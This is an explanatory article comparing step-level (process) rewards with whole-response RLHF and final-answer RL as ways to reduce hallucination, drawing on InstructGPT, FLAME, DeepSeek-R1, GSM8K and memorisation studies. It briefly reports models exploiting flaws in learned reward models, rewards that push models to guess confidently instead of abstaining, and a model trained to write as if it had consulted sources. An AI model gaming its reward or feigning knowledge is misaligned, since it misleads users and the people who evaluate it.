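# Does process-based training reduce hallucination in language models compared with outcome-based RLHF?

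## What is compared: step rewards, whole-response rewards and kinds of hallucination

Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning that they produce false or unsupported statements as fluently and confidently as true ones. Developers can try to reduce this in the later part of training, when the model writes responses, a scoring system rates them, and a learning algorithm makes the highly rated kind more likely. The scoring system can rate the response as a whole (outcome supervision) or each step or sentence in it (process supervision). Process supervision is like a mathematics teacher marking every line of working instead of only the final answer.

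OpenAI's post *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (31 May 2023) introduced a wide public to the idea that process supervision reduces hallucination. OpenAI wrote that even the best models still make "logical mistakes, often called hallucinations". It reported that a model trained with feedback on each step judged solutions to mathematics problems better than one trained with feedback on final results, but said it was not yet known how far this extended beyond mathematics.

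The headlines did not mention mathematics. ITPro, in *OpenAI aims to reduce generative AI 'hallucinations' with new training method*, suggested that the method might help customer-facing chatbots and image generators, though it quoted OpenAI's caveat. Verdict, in *OpenAI to combat AI hallucinations but experts are sceptical*, defined hallucination as chatbots producing misinformation as if it were fact. The International Business Times set the story beside that of a New York lawyer who faced possible sanctions over a brief full of court cases that ChatGPT had made up. An invented court case is a factual error rather than a logical one, because every step from the case to the conclusion may be sound even though the case does not exist. According to the *CNBC* notice (2023) from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), Ben Winters, a lawyer there, told CNBC he doubted that the method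 alone would do much about incorrect results "in the wild".

Whether he was right depends on what one sets against process supervision, and on which failures one counts.

### How a reward changes a model

A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and draws each from a set of probabilities over possible next tokens. Reinforcement learning, or RL, shifts those probabilities. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, boils a family of algorithms down to one line:

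$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ for the probability of token $a_t$ after the text so far, $s_t$. The gradient term is the direction of change in the weights that would make the token more likely. The number $\Psi_t$, usually an "advantage", sets the sign and size of the change, so a positive advantage makes the token more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The rewards being compared differ in how they determine $\Psi_t$.

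A popular way to compute it is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares several responses to one prompt. In the version that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) gives for outcome supervision, the model writes a group of responses, response $i$ gets a score $r_i$, and every token in that response receives the same advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

These updates work only on text that the model produced. A negative advantage on a wrong date makes the model less likely to write that date, but does not indicate the right one. RL can reinforce the right date only if the model sometimes writes it and gets a reward for it.

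### Two outcome rewards, one name

"Outcome-based" covers two quite different training methods.

Standard RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) rewards what people prefer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations that people had written. Contractors then ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and a reward model, a second model that learns to score responses, learned to predict which output they would prefer. Finally an RL algorithm called PPO adjusted the language model to raise that score. The reward model gives one number to a whole response. Its usual form, as Lambert explains, turns the scores of two responses into the probability that a person prefers response 1:

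$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

Only the difference counts. Adding ten points to every response would change nothing, so no score on this scale means "true".

Final-answer RL uses no human judge. The term comes from *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), by Uesato, Kushman and colleagues. They had a model write many solutions to each problem, then fine-tuned it on those whose final answer matched the reference. Lambert calls the broader family reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A prominent later case is R1-Zero, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reward made of two rules, one for a correct answer and one for the required format. DeepSeek used no learned reward models, whether outcome-based or process-based, for the reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit the flaws of such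 scorers during large-scale training.

The same model can be trained with both rule-based and preference rewards. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how R1, the successor to R1-Zero, went through one RL stage with only rule-based rewards and a later one that added preference rewards for helpfulness and safety.

Final-answer RL and RLHF are different baselines because they miss different errors. Checking only the final answer ignores everything before it. A person ranking whole responses may notice a false sentence, but may give more weight to a pleasant tone or a fuller explanation. So a method that produces fewer false statements than final-answer RL does not necessarily produce fewer than RLHF. OpenAI's 2023 comparison used final-answer feedback as its baseline and did not include RLHF.

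### What counts as a step reward

Process supervision needs a label for each step, and researchers have used more than one kind. Uesato and colleagues asked people to mark the first major mistake in a solution, defined as a step that states something incorrect or that the model would have to undo to reach the right solution. Steps before the mistake counted as correct, and that step and all later ones as incorrect. Their process-supervised reward model (PRM) learned from these labels to predict whether the steps so far were correct. Their outcome-supervised reward model (ORM) also gave a prediction after every step, but it was trained on whether the finished solution reached the right answer. An ORM can therefore score each step even if nobody has labelled the steps.

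A hybrid method rewards each step according to the final answers it leads to. Lambert notes that one can label a step by letting the model continue from it several times and recording how often it reaches the right answer. This measures whether the step tends to lead to the right answer, which a false step may also do.

### Three failures called hallucination

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines a factual hallucination as text that conflicts with world knowledge. OpenAI now uses a similar definition. Its 2023 definition included "logical mistakes", but its post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucination as a model confidently giving an answer that isn't true.

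A faithfulness hallucination is a statement that the supplied text contradicts or does not support, such as a figure in a summary that appears nowhere in the article. Faithfulness is judged only against the supplied text, so a summary that repeats an error in the article is still faithful.

A reasoning error is an invalid step in a derivation. Many authors would not call this hallucination, but some taxonomies do. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) puts contradictions between reasoning steps under faithfulness, and *HAD* (2025) does the same with flawed reasoning. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) counts even a response in which every statement is true as a "procedural hallucination" if the model reached it by bad reasoning or without proper evidence. Definitions therefore vary, and *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large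 Language Models* (2025) names this inconsistency as a serious obstacle to benchmarking.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give good reason to think the three failures do not all have the same cause. If they did, the disagreement would matter less, because a cure for one would probably help with the others. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. They also asked it for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts.

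A model can work out the letter count from the prompt, so rewarding it for spelling the word and counting as it goes could teach a procedure that works for other words. No such procedure exists for birthdays, which Kalai and colleagues call arbitrary facts because the training data contain no pattern from which to infer them. Their theory implies that if a fifth of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a model fresh from its initial training should hallucinate on at least a fifth of birthday facts. Correcting one person's birthday doesn't help the model with another's. The general skill a reward can teach here is knowing when to say "I don't know", which is different from taking valid steps.

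Faithfulness is a different skill from recall or reasoning. The information is already in the model's context, so the model has to stick to the source, which takes no recall and often little derivation. A model trained on algebra has had little practice at this. Training one of these three skills could improve the others, and experiments could show whether it does, but a drop in reasoning errors is not in itself evidence that a model invents fewer facts.

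### One answer under each reward

Suppose the prompt is "In which century did the author of *Frankenstein* die?" and a model writes three sentences:

1. Mary Shelley wrote *Frankenstein*.
2. She died in 1871.
3. So the author of *Frankenstein* died in the nineteenth century.

Shelley died in 1851, so the middle sentence is a factual hallucination. The last sentence is right, and there is no reasoning error because 1871 is also in the nineteenth century. If the prompt supplied a source text, the middle sentence may also be a faithfulness hallucination. It would contradict a biography that gives 1851 and would be unsupported by one with no dates. If the biography misprinted the year as 1871, the sentence would be faithful to the source but still factually wrong.

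Final-answer RL gives the response a reward of 1 because "nineteenth century" matches the reference. Suppose the model wrote four responses and two of them had the correct final answer. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each token in this response, including those in "1871", gets an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1. Training therefore makes the false date more likely. If all four final answers had been correct, every advantage would be zero and the false date would be neither reinforced nor penalized.

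Under standard RLHF, the reward model scores the response, and the response's advantage, *s*, may be positive or negative. A labeller who did not look up the date might well prefer this fuller answer to the bare reply "The nineteenth century". GRPO gives every token the same advantage, *s*. PPO, which Ouyang and colleagues used, has an extra network that estimates the expected reward as the text proceeds, so the advantage can vary along the response. But the reward model still gives the whole response one score, which does not show where the error is.

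The effect of process supervision on a false sentence depends heavily on how sentences are labelled and how their rewards are assigned to tokens. If only the second of three sentences is false, the marks are 1, 0, 1. *DeepSeekMath* normalises the step rewards and then gives each token the sum of the rewards from its own step onwards. If half of all the sentences in the group are correct, a true sentence is worth +1 and a false one −1. The false sentence then receives −1 for itself and +1 for the true sentence after it, so its total is zero and it is not penalised. If each sentence is instead marked by whether the response is correct so far, the marks are 1, 0, 0, and under the same assumptions the true sentences before and after the false one are penalised too.

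| Reward | Sentence 1 (true) | Sentence 2 (false) | Sentence 3 (true) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-answer RL | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Standard RLHF (with GRPO) | *s* | *s* | *s* |
| Process: each sentence keeps its own reward | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Process: later rewards added | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Process: "correct so far" labels, later rewards added | −1 | −2 | −1 |

These numbers are illustrative, and a different group average would change them. Uesato and colleagues avoided the issue by generating 96 candidates for each step, keeping the one the PRM scored highest, and continuing from there. A candidate with 1851 would be chosen over one with 1871, provided that the PRM scored the two correctly.

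The hybrid labels do worst here. If the model continues from "She died in 1871" a hundred times, nearly every continuation will give the nineteenth century as its answer, so the false sentence gets close to the full score from a reward that is formally process supervision.

### Three differences that often change together

When a study reports that a process reward beat an outcome reward, the two may have differed in at least three ways. The score may apply to a step, a sentence or a whole response. It may measure correctness, support in a supplied text, or human preference. It may come from a person, a string-matching program, or another model with or without access to a search engine.

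The unit scored, the criterion and the source of the labels tend to change together for a practical reason. A program can compare a final number with a reference number, but it cannot do the same for a sentence of free prose, so scoring sentences usually requires human annotators or a model. Uesato and colleagues measured correctness in both arms of their comparison, but the labels for final answers came from string matching and the labels for steps came from human annotators. Comparing standard RLHF with a sentence-by-sentence fact-checker changes all three at once. If false statements then become rarer, the cause may be the finer unit, or it may simply be that the statements were checked for accuracy.

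A cleaner test would keep the checker and the criterion fixed. Suppose one fact-checker marks the three sentences about Shelley 1, 0 and 1. In one training run, each sentence receives its own mark as a reward. In the other, the whole response receives the average, 0.67. If this response is compared with one that has three true sentences and scores 1, it falls below the average of the two, and training makes all its tokens less likely, including the false date. A whole-response reward can therefore penalize a false sentence if its checker looks for false sentences, but it also penalizes the two true sentences in the same response.

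## How rewarding whole responses leaves or adds false content

In standard RLHF the judge is a person with a preference, and nothing in the procedure requires that person to look for false sentences. When Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT, the RLHF version of GPT-3, they showed labellers between four and nine responses to each prompt and asked for a ranking. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so nine responses yield 36 comparisons. The reward model learned from the pairs by minimising this loss:

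$$L = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \, \mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the response the labeller ranked higher, $y_l$ is the other response, $r$ is the reward model's score, and $\sigma$ of the gap between the scores is the preference probability given earlier. If the two scores are equal, the pair contributes log 2, or about 0.69. The contribution falls to 0.13 if $y_w$ scores two points higher than $y_l$, and rises to 2.13 if it scores two points lower.

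The truth of a response affects this loss only through the choice of $y_w$. A false sentence lowers a response's score only if labellers noticed similar false sentences and ranked responses lower for them, and the reward model learned from those rankings to detect such sentences in new text.

InstructGPT had weaknesses at each of these points. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers put helpfulness first in the training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. Labellers agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons, and the reward model correctly predicted about 72% of the choices made by the labellers whose data it was trained on. Its only input was the prompt and the response. It had 6 billion parameters, against 175 billion for the largest model it scored, so it probably contained less factual knowledge than that model.

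Rewarding whole responses can favour detailed falsehoods, as a toy calculation shows. Suppose labellers give one point for each extra detail, deduct three for each falsehood they notice, and notice one falsehood in five. If a response adds ten details and half are false, it gains ten points and loses three on average. Even if all ten were false, it would gain ten and lose six, so adding them would still raise its score. Confidence can also raise the score, because a labeller who doesn't know the right date may well prefer a definite date to a hedge.

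The RL stage then maximises the learned score minus a penalty for drifting from the supervised model. The penalty limits how far the model drifts, regardless of whether it drifts towards true or false details.

### What happened to InstructGPT and Llama 2

Ouyang and colleagues had labellers record whether a response made up information in "closed-domain" tasks such as summarisation, where the content should come from the supplied text. GPT-3 made up information in 41% of cases and InstructGPT in 21%. This lower rate of faithfulness hallucination appears to be a good result for RLHF.

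But InstructGPT learned from human-written demonstrations before it learned from preferences, so isolating the effect of the reward requires comparing it with the intermediate supervised model, which was fine-tuned only on the demonstrations. A personal website has a copy of OpenAI's post announcing the models, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), with a results table that covers all three. It gives hallucination rates of 41.4% for GPT-3, 7.8% for the supervised model and 17.2% for InstructGPT. If the copy is accurate, the demonstrations produced all of the improvement and the RL stage reversed more than a quarter of it.

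The same table has a result in the opposite direction. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, GPT-3 scored 0.224, the supervised model 0.206 and InstructGPT 0.413, where higher is better. The table can therefore reasonably be read as showing either that RLHF reduces hallucination or that it increases it. One possible reason the results differ is that a labeller can often recognise a popular myth unaided, but has to compare a summary with its source line by line to catch an invented detail.

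In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) tracked factual hallucination through each stage of training. They fine-tuned Llama-2 70B, an open model from Meta, on 3,200 instructions with human-written answers. For the preference stage, they used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate RL loop. As in standard RLHF, each response received a single score, but the scores came from the fine-tuned model itself and involved no human preferences. They then requested biographies of 183 people and computed FActScore, which splits a text into short factual claims and gives the share that are correct.

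| Llama-2 70B | Claim precision | Correct claims per biography | False claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 53.1% | 15.3 | 13.5 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 44.7% | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| After DPO | 42.3% | 24.6 | 35.0 |

Most of the fall in precision came from the supervised stage, before any training on preferences. DPO then added a net 3.5 correct claims and 8.2 false ones to each biography. On general instructions, an automatic judge based on GPT-4 nonetheless preferred the DPO model's answers 72.9% of the time. The problem is clearest in the biographies of little-known people. For Marianne McAndrew, a rare name in the test set, the supervised model wrote a fairly short biography, while the DPO model wrote a detailed one with many wrong facts. For the better-known Ji Sung, both models wrote detailed and mostly correct biographies.

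The preference stage had mixed effects on claim precision, however, which is the share of claims that are true. DPO raised precision from 38.6% to 41.6% on fact-based questions from a general instruction benchmark, but lowered it from 54.4% to 52.9% on another set of knowledge questions. The number of false claims per response rose on both sets because the responses became much longer.

Lin and colleagues attribute much of the damage to unfamiliar facts, and a smaller experiment with Llama-2 7B supports this explanation. When the model wrote biographies, 55.4% of its claims were correct with retrieved documents and 39.1% without them. After DPO trained it to prefer the biographies written with documents to those written without, its precision without documents fell to 23.5%. It had apparently learned to write as if it had looked things up. When DPO instead trained it to prefer the more accurate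 of its own biographies to the less accurate, precision rose to 41.6%. Both runs compared whole biographies, so comparing whole responses cannot by itself explain why precision fell in one and rose in the other.

GPT-3 and Llama 2 are several generations old, so these effects may differ in size in current models. The weakness in the loss is more general, because a reward model trained on preferences gets information about truth only from what the judges noticed and from its earlier training.

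### Why a guess pays under final-answer RL

Final-answer RL removes the judge's preference for detail but encourages guessing. Suppose a right answer gets a reward of 1 and anything else gets 0. A guess with probability $p$ of being right gets $p$ on average, while "I don't know" always gets 0. Guessing therefore has the higher expected reward whenever $p$ is above zero, even for a birthday, where a blind guess has about one chance in 365 of being right. Kalai and colleagues see the same incentive in benchmarks that give credit for correct guesses and none for abstaining.

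GRPO turns this incentive into specific updates. If a share $q$ of the responses to a prompt is right, with $q$ strictly between 0 and 1, the advantages are

$$A_{\text{right}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}}, \qquad A_{\text{other}} = -\sqrt{\frac{q}{1-q}}$$

A model might answer a question about an obscure person's birthday eight times, saying "I don't know" six times, giving a wrong date once and guessing the right date once. The lucky guess receives an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others −0.38, so training discourages the honest abstentions as much as the wrong date. If neither guess had been right, every advantage would have been zero, and training would not have discouraged the wrong guesses. A reward that deducts points for wrong answers, or gives some for abstention, changes this calculation. In standard RLHF, the score for "I don't know" depends on what the labellers thought of such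 replies.

The argument gives the direction of the effect but not its size, and it applies only to questions on which the model sometimes abstains. If a model already answers every question, final-answer RL can reduce false answers by making more answers correct. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, trained six open models with final-answer rewards on two sets of knowledge questions. Over two passes through the training questions, accuracy on unseen questions rose by an average of 8.9 percentage points on one set and 3.2 on the other.

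### Three arguments from theory

Li and Ng (2025) go further in *The Hallucination Dilemma* and argue that training with a 1/0 reward itself induces hallucination, through noisy updates, forced variety and confident errors. They use this argument to motivate a method that checks each reasoning sentence against evidence.

Take the noise first. Suppose the model answers correctly with probability $p$, and let $g$ be the gradient that makes the correct answer more likely. One sampled response then contributes $g$ with probability $p$ and zero otherwise, so the variance of the update is

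$$p(1-p)\,\lVert g \rVert^2$$

Li and Ng's theorem holds that this is extremely high when $p$ is small. As a statement about the variance that is wrong. The factor $p(1-p)$ peaks at 0.25 when $p$ is one half, and at $p = 0.01$ it is about 0.01. What does become large is the variance relative to the squared mean:

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,\lVert g \rVert^2}{p^2\,\lVert g \rVert^2} = \frac{1-p}{p}$$

This ratio is 1 when $p$ is one half and 99 when $p$ is 0.01. They discuss variance relative to the mean in their proof, so the repaired claim is probably close to what they intended. It implies that a model learns erratically from questions it rarely gets right. But erratic learning doesn't by itself favour false answers. Noisy updates might damage knowledge the model already had, though the theorem doesn't show that they do.

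The claim about variety is less rigorous. Li and Ng argue that a model must keep sampling widely to find right answers, so its entropy (a measure of how spread out its outputs are) must stay above some minimum, and that spread-out outputs include more hallucinations. They get the minimum by assuming that every unexplored answer keeps at least some small probability, but the reward does not enforce this. A model can earn the highest possible reward by giving the right answer every time, with no variety in its answers. RL often reduces entropy in practice, and Atmakuru and Goyal designed a control group partly to rule out "entropy collapse" as an explanation of their results. Outputs can also vary in wording while agreeing on the facts. Li and Ng's account could still be right for some stage of training, but it is an unproven hypothesis despite its mathematical notation.

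Li and Ng's point about confident errors is their soundest. A model that always gives the same wrong answer always earns zero reward, so the gradient is zero and training does not change the model. They call this state a spurious local optimum, although they acknowledge that it is a minimum of the reward surrounded by a flat plateau. A real model can escape in principle, because it rarely assigns the right answer a probability of exactly zero. But if the right answer has a one in a thousand chance and training samples eight responses at a time, more than 99% of these groups will contain no right answer and produce no update from the reward. This explains well how final-answer RL can leave an existing false belief uncorrected, but not why new ones would appear.

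### Do models hallucinate more after this training?

Li and Ng also compared models with and without reasoning training on three hallucination tests. The table shows two of their six pairs, DeepSeek-V3 with R1 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. It also includes GPT-4o and o1, which Li and Ng scored on the same tests but did not pair. Higher scores are better.

| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA |
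|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.0 | 70.6 | 59.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.2 | 51.8 | 51.1 |
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 62.6 | 53.1 |
| o1 | 62.4 | 70.2 | 56.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7 | 38.4 | 32.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 6.9 | 11.6 | 3.1 |

R1 did worse than V3 on all three tests, which fits the theory. Li and Ng then examined 200 HaluEval-QA questions that V3 had answered correctly and R1 had not, and traced most of R1's errors to faulty intermediate reasoning. They suggest the cause may be a reward that ignores the reasoning. But R1's training also included preference rewards for helpfulness and safety, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the final-answer reward.

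OpenAI's o1 was also trained with RL on long reasoning, and it outscored GPT-4o on all three tests. So either reasoning-oriented RL does not always increase hallucination, or something else in o1's training more than offset the increase.

The largest falls are in models that had no RL of this kind. Four of Li and Ng's six pairs consist of an ordinary model and a "distilled" one, which DeepSeek had fine-tuned on long reasoning texts written by R1. This is supervised learning from another model's output, so these pairs are evidence about imitation and have little bearing on the effects of a reward. Lin and colleagues had already seen precision fall after training on text with facts the model may not have known, and something similar could be happening here.

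On HaluEval-QA, the model must pick the correct one of two candidate answers, so random guessing would score about 50. R1 scores barely above that, and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scores 11.6, which is too far below chance to be explained by ignorance alone. Either the distilled model systematically picks the false answer, or it often fails to produce an answer that the scorer accepts. Li and Ng's classification of R1's errors includes a residual category for incomplete outputs and mismatches with the reference, so bad formatting may account for part of what the test counts as hallucination.

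### Models remember what they made up

A better test would follow individual false statements through training and compare those the reward reinforced with those it didn't. Atmakuru and Goyal did this with their six models, which include Qwen3 models of 4 to 30 billion parameters and two Olmo models. The questions came from TriviaQA, which covers general knowledge, and QuALITY, which covers stories and articles that the models had studied in an extra round of training but could not consult when answering.

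For each training question, the researchers took a response with the right final answer and used another model, GPT-4.1-mini, to find a false statement in the response's reasoning. In their example, a model correctly names Mount Everest after reasoning that the mountain is in Arizona. GPT-4.1-mini checked statements against the source text for QuALITY and searched the web for TriviaQA. One of the researchers rechecked 200 of the TriviaQA statements that GPT-4.1-mini had flagged as false, and 98% of them were false.

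They then turned each false statement $h$ into a multiple-choice question, with $h$ as one option among four, and put it to versions of the model saved at regular intervals during training. Let $a(M_j, h)$ be 1 if version $M_j$ picks the false statement and 0 otherwise, let $M_{t_h}$ be the last version saved before the update that contained it, and let $M_T$ be the final version. The memorisation score is

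$$m(h) = \frac{1}{T - t_h}\sum_{j=t_h+1}^{T} a(M_j, h) \; - \; a(M_{t_h}, h)$$

A positive average means that the models chose their own false statements more often after training on them. For comparison, Atmakuru and Goyal collected false statements from held-out questions, which the models never trained on, and from responses whose final answers were wrong. The averages over the six models, in percentage points, are these:

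| Origin of the false statement | QuALITY | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Response with a right final answer | +5.66 | +4.01 |
| Held-out question | +0.47 | −0.13 |
| Response with a wrong final answer | −0.17 | −1.98 |

All six models had clearly positive scores in the first row on both sets of questions. The bottom row shows that models did not retain false statements from wrong-answer responses, and on TriviaQA their recall of those statements fell. If models remembered whatever they wrote during training, they should have retained these statements too. The sign of the reward therefore seems to matter, as it did in the Shelley example, where the false date "1871" received a positive advantage because the century was correct.

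In a sample of responses that answered TriviaQA questions correctly, 27% to 46% of the reasoning sentences contained such a false statement, depending on the model. For QuALITY, the range was 44% to 55%.

The effect was generally stronger for harder questions. Atmakuru and Goyal suggest an explanation based on the GRPO formula. When only one of eight responses is correct, GRPO gives every token in it an advantage of 2.65, compared with 0.38 for each token in a correct response when seven of the eight are correct. It therefore reinforces any falsehoods in the rare correct response seven times as strongly. This weighting is useful in mathematics, where a rare correct response may contain a method worth learning, but trivia questions may involve no such method.

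They also replaced one of the wrong options with "None of the above". After the update that contained the false statement, the models chose this option 7.2 percentage points less often on average. For held-out questions, the average change was 0.07 points. The finding concerns particular false statements that the reward had reinforced, not a general loss of abstention, but it suggests that final-answer RL can reduce abstention in a second way, besides giving models an incentive to guess.

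Several remedies made little difference. Adding a penalty for drifting from the starting model lowered the QuALITY average by about half a point. Replacing GRPO with PPO barely changed the scores, which is unsurprising because both algorithms optimized the same final-answer reward. Another pass through the training data did not generally make the models forget.

How much this matters to a user is less clear. Picking a false statement from four options is easier than producing it unprompted, and Atmakuru and Goyal warn against reading their scores as rates of hallucination in free text. But the models also assigned the reinforced statements a higher probability when given only the original question, which is somewhat closer to ordinary use. In a sample of 200 of the TriviaQA multiple-choice questions, 39 also offered the true answer. On these, choices of the truth fell from 27 to 15 and choices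 of the falsehood rose from 8 to 14. The sample is small, but the models evidently lost some true answers. Their accuracy on unseen questions still rose, so the same training improved final answers while reinforcing false statements made along the way.

Atmakuru and Goyal found a fault in final-answer RL, but they trained no model with step rewards and so did not test whether these would fix it. Anyone designing a step reward would also have to decide how to score retracted statements. Reasoning models often propose something false and then retract it, and on TriviaQA the models memorised retracted falsehoods about as well as other falsehoods, with a gap of at most 0.18 points for any model. A step reward that doesn't penalise retracted falsehoods might therefore let the model memorise them, while one that penalises every false statement might discourage it from proposing and rejecting ideas,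 which helps it solve mathematics problems.

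## Step-level supervision in mathematics

Atmakuru and Goyal looked for false statements only in models trained on final answers. In mathematics, researchers have trained models with both kinds of supervision and had people check the steps. Mathematics suits this comparison because a program can check a final number and a person can check each step without looking anything up. But most of the errors are reasoning errors, which are very different from fabrications such as an invented court case.

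### The first comparison

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind used GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems with human-written worked solutions. They trained on 7,118 problems and tested on 1,319 others. All their systems started from the same 70-billion-parameter language model. Before RL, the model either had only five worked examples in its prompt (the "few-shot" state) or was fine-tuned on the worked solutions to the training problems. Uesato and colleagues count this supervised fine-tuning as process supervision because it shows the model every step it should write.

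Their RL algorithm, expert iteration, is simpler than GRPO. The model writes solutions, a selection rule picks some of them, and the model trains to imitate the ones picked. They ran five rounds of this with three different rules:

- Final-answer RL took 96 solutions to each problem and kept those with the right final answer (all of them from the few-shot start, one at random from the fine-tuned start).
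- RL against the ORM kept whichever of the 96 solutions the ORM scored highest.
- RL against the PRM selected one step at a time, as described earlier.

Expert iteration has no negative advantages, so it never penalizes a false step. The model imitates the step if it passes selection and otherwise never trains on it.

The two reward models were trained on very different amounts of data. Human annotators labelled 1,560 solutions for the PRM, producing 9,856 step labels. The ORM needed no annotators, so it could learn from 96 solutions to every training problem, roughly 680,000 in all. Because there were so few step labels, Uesato and colleagues started the PRM from the ORM's weights, so their PRM is an ORM with some further training on steps.

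At test time the model again wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and the researchers selected one. Without a reward model, they found the most common final answer and picked a random solution that reached it. With a reward model, they counted each solution as a vote for its final answer, weighted by its reward model score, and picked the highest-scoring solution that reached the winning answer. People then checked 200 solutions with correct final answers from each of ten systems. The trace error rate is the share of these solutions with at least one wrong step.

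| Start | Reward in RL | Solution selected by | Trace error (range) | Wrong final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot | Final answer | Majority vote | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) | 23.5% |
| Few-shot | Final answer | ORM | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) | 16.6% |
| Few-shot | ORM | ORM | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) | 13.8% |
| Worked solutions | No RL | Majority vote | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) | 22.3% |
| Worked solutions | Final answer | Majority vote | 12.1% (4.6–19.6) | 20.2% |
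| Worked solutions | No RL | ORM | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) | 14.8% |
| Worked solutions | No RL | PRM | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) | 14.1% |
| Worked solutions | Final answer | ORM | 3.7% (0.5–6.9) | 14.2% |
| Worked solutions | ORM | ORM | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) | 12.7% |
| Worked solutions | PRM | PRM | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) | 12.9% |

The ranges reflect disagreement between the two raters who checked each solution, and are not confidence intervals. The lower figure counts a solution as wrong only if both raters found a wrong step, the upper figure if either did, and the main figure is the average. The raters agreed on 87% of solutions, but since most solutions were fine, they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was only 0.34. Uesato and colleagues print five solutions that raters marked as wrong, but they consider one of these, in which the rater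 objected to a blank line, to be correct.

### What lowered the trace errors

Once the model had been fine-tuned on worked solutions, the choice of reward made little difference to trace error. With a reward model selecting the solutions, the trace error rate was 3.7% for final-answer RL, 3.4% for RL against the ORM and 3.8% for RL against the PRM. The gap between 3.4% and 3.8% is less than one solution in a sample of 200. The starting point made a far larger difference. Final-answer RL with ORM selection gave 12.4% trace error from the few-shot start and 3.7% from the fine-tuned one.

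Uesato and colleagues write that low trace error requires process-based feedback or a reward model that emulates it, and they give 12.4% as the best result for RL directly against final answers, but their own table lists a result of 3.7%. The two figures are consistent if the worked solutions count as process feedback, as the paper treats them. In that case, the feedback that helped was human solutions to imitate rather than a reward for each step. Any percentage reduction computed from this table depends heavily on which two rows are compared.

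From the few-shot start, which used no worked solutions, replacing the final-answer check with the ORM cut trace errors from 12.4% to 5.5% without any step labels. Uesato and colleagues did not report RL against a PRM from this start. That comparison would be the most useful, because step labels had the most room to help there.

Selection alone also accounted for much of the reduction in reasoning errors. Without RL, the fine-tuned model's rate fell from 11.4% to 4.4% when the ORM chose among its solutions, and to 3.5% when the PRM did. For the systems trained against a reward model, raters saw only solutions selected by the same kind of reward model, so the table doesn't show how many wrong steps such a model makes in a single ordinary attempt. Only final-answer error rates are available for single attempts: 41.1% before RL, 35.0% after final-answer RL, 34.4% after RL against the PRM and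 31.2% after RL against the ORM.

Uesato and colleagues give a deliberately bad example of a solution that final-answer RL lets through. The model had to work out how many face masks Tyrion uses every two days if he changes his mask twice every time he goes out and goes out three times a day. The few-shot model trained on final answers correctly calculated six masks a day. It then wrote that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two, and got the correct answer, 12. A reward that checks only the final answer gives this solution full marks, even though the sentences around the arithmetic are nonsense.

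### Why the ORM learned to check steps

An ORM is trained on outcome labels, which mark every step in a solution as correct or incorrect based on the final answer. If a solution has five correct steps and then an error that makes the answer wrong, all of its steps are labeled incorrect. Yet on a validation set of 913 steps, the ORM's predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time and with outcome labels only 77% of the time.

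Any good predictor would show part of this pattern. After five good steps, the ORM can't detect a mistake that comes later, so it predicts success, which matches the step label but not the outcome label. This can't be the whole explanation, however, because Uesato and colleagues found the same pattern on the last step alone, when any mistake is already on the page. There the two kinds of label differ only for solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad step is easier for a model than working out the answer internally and comparing. The trace errors support this explanation. All the solutions that the raters checked had correct final answers, so an ORM that merely predicted final answers would have been unlikely to favour the ones with sound steps.

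They warn that this may be specific to mathematics. In arithmetic, a wrong step rarely leads to the right answer, so a correct answer is a good proxy for correct steps. It would be a poor proxy in the Shelley example. An ORM trained on questions about centuries would be given many solutions that are labelled correct but contain false dates, so it would not learn to penalise those dates.

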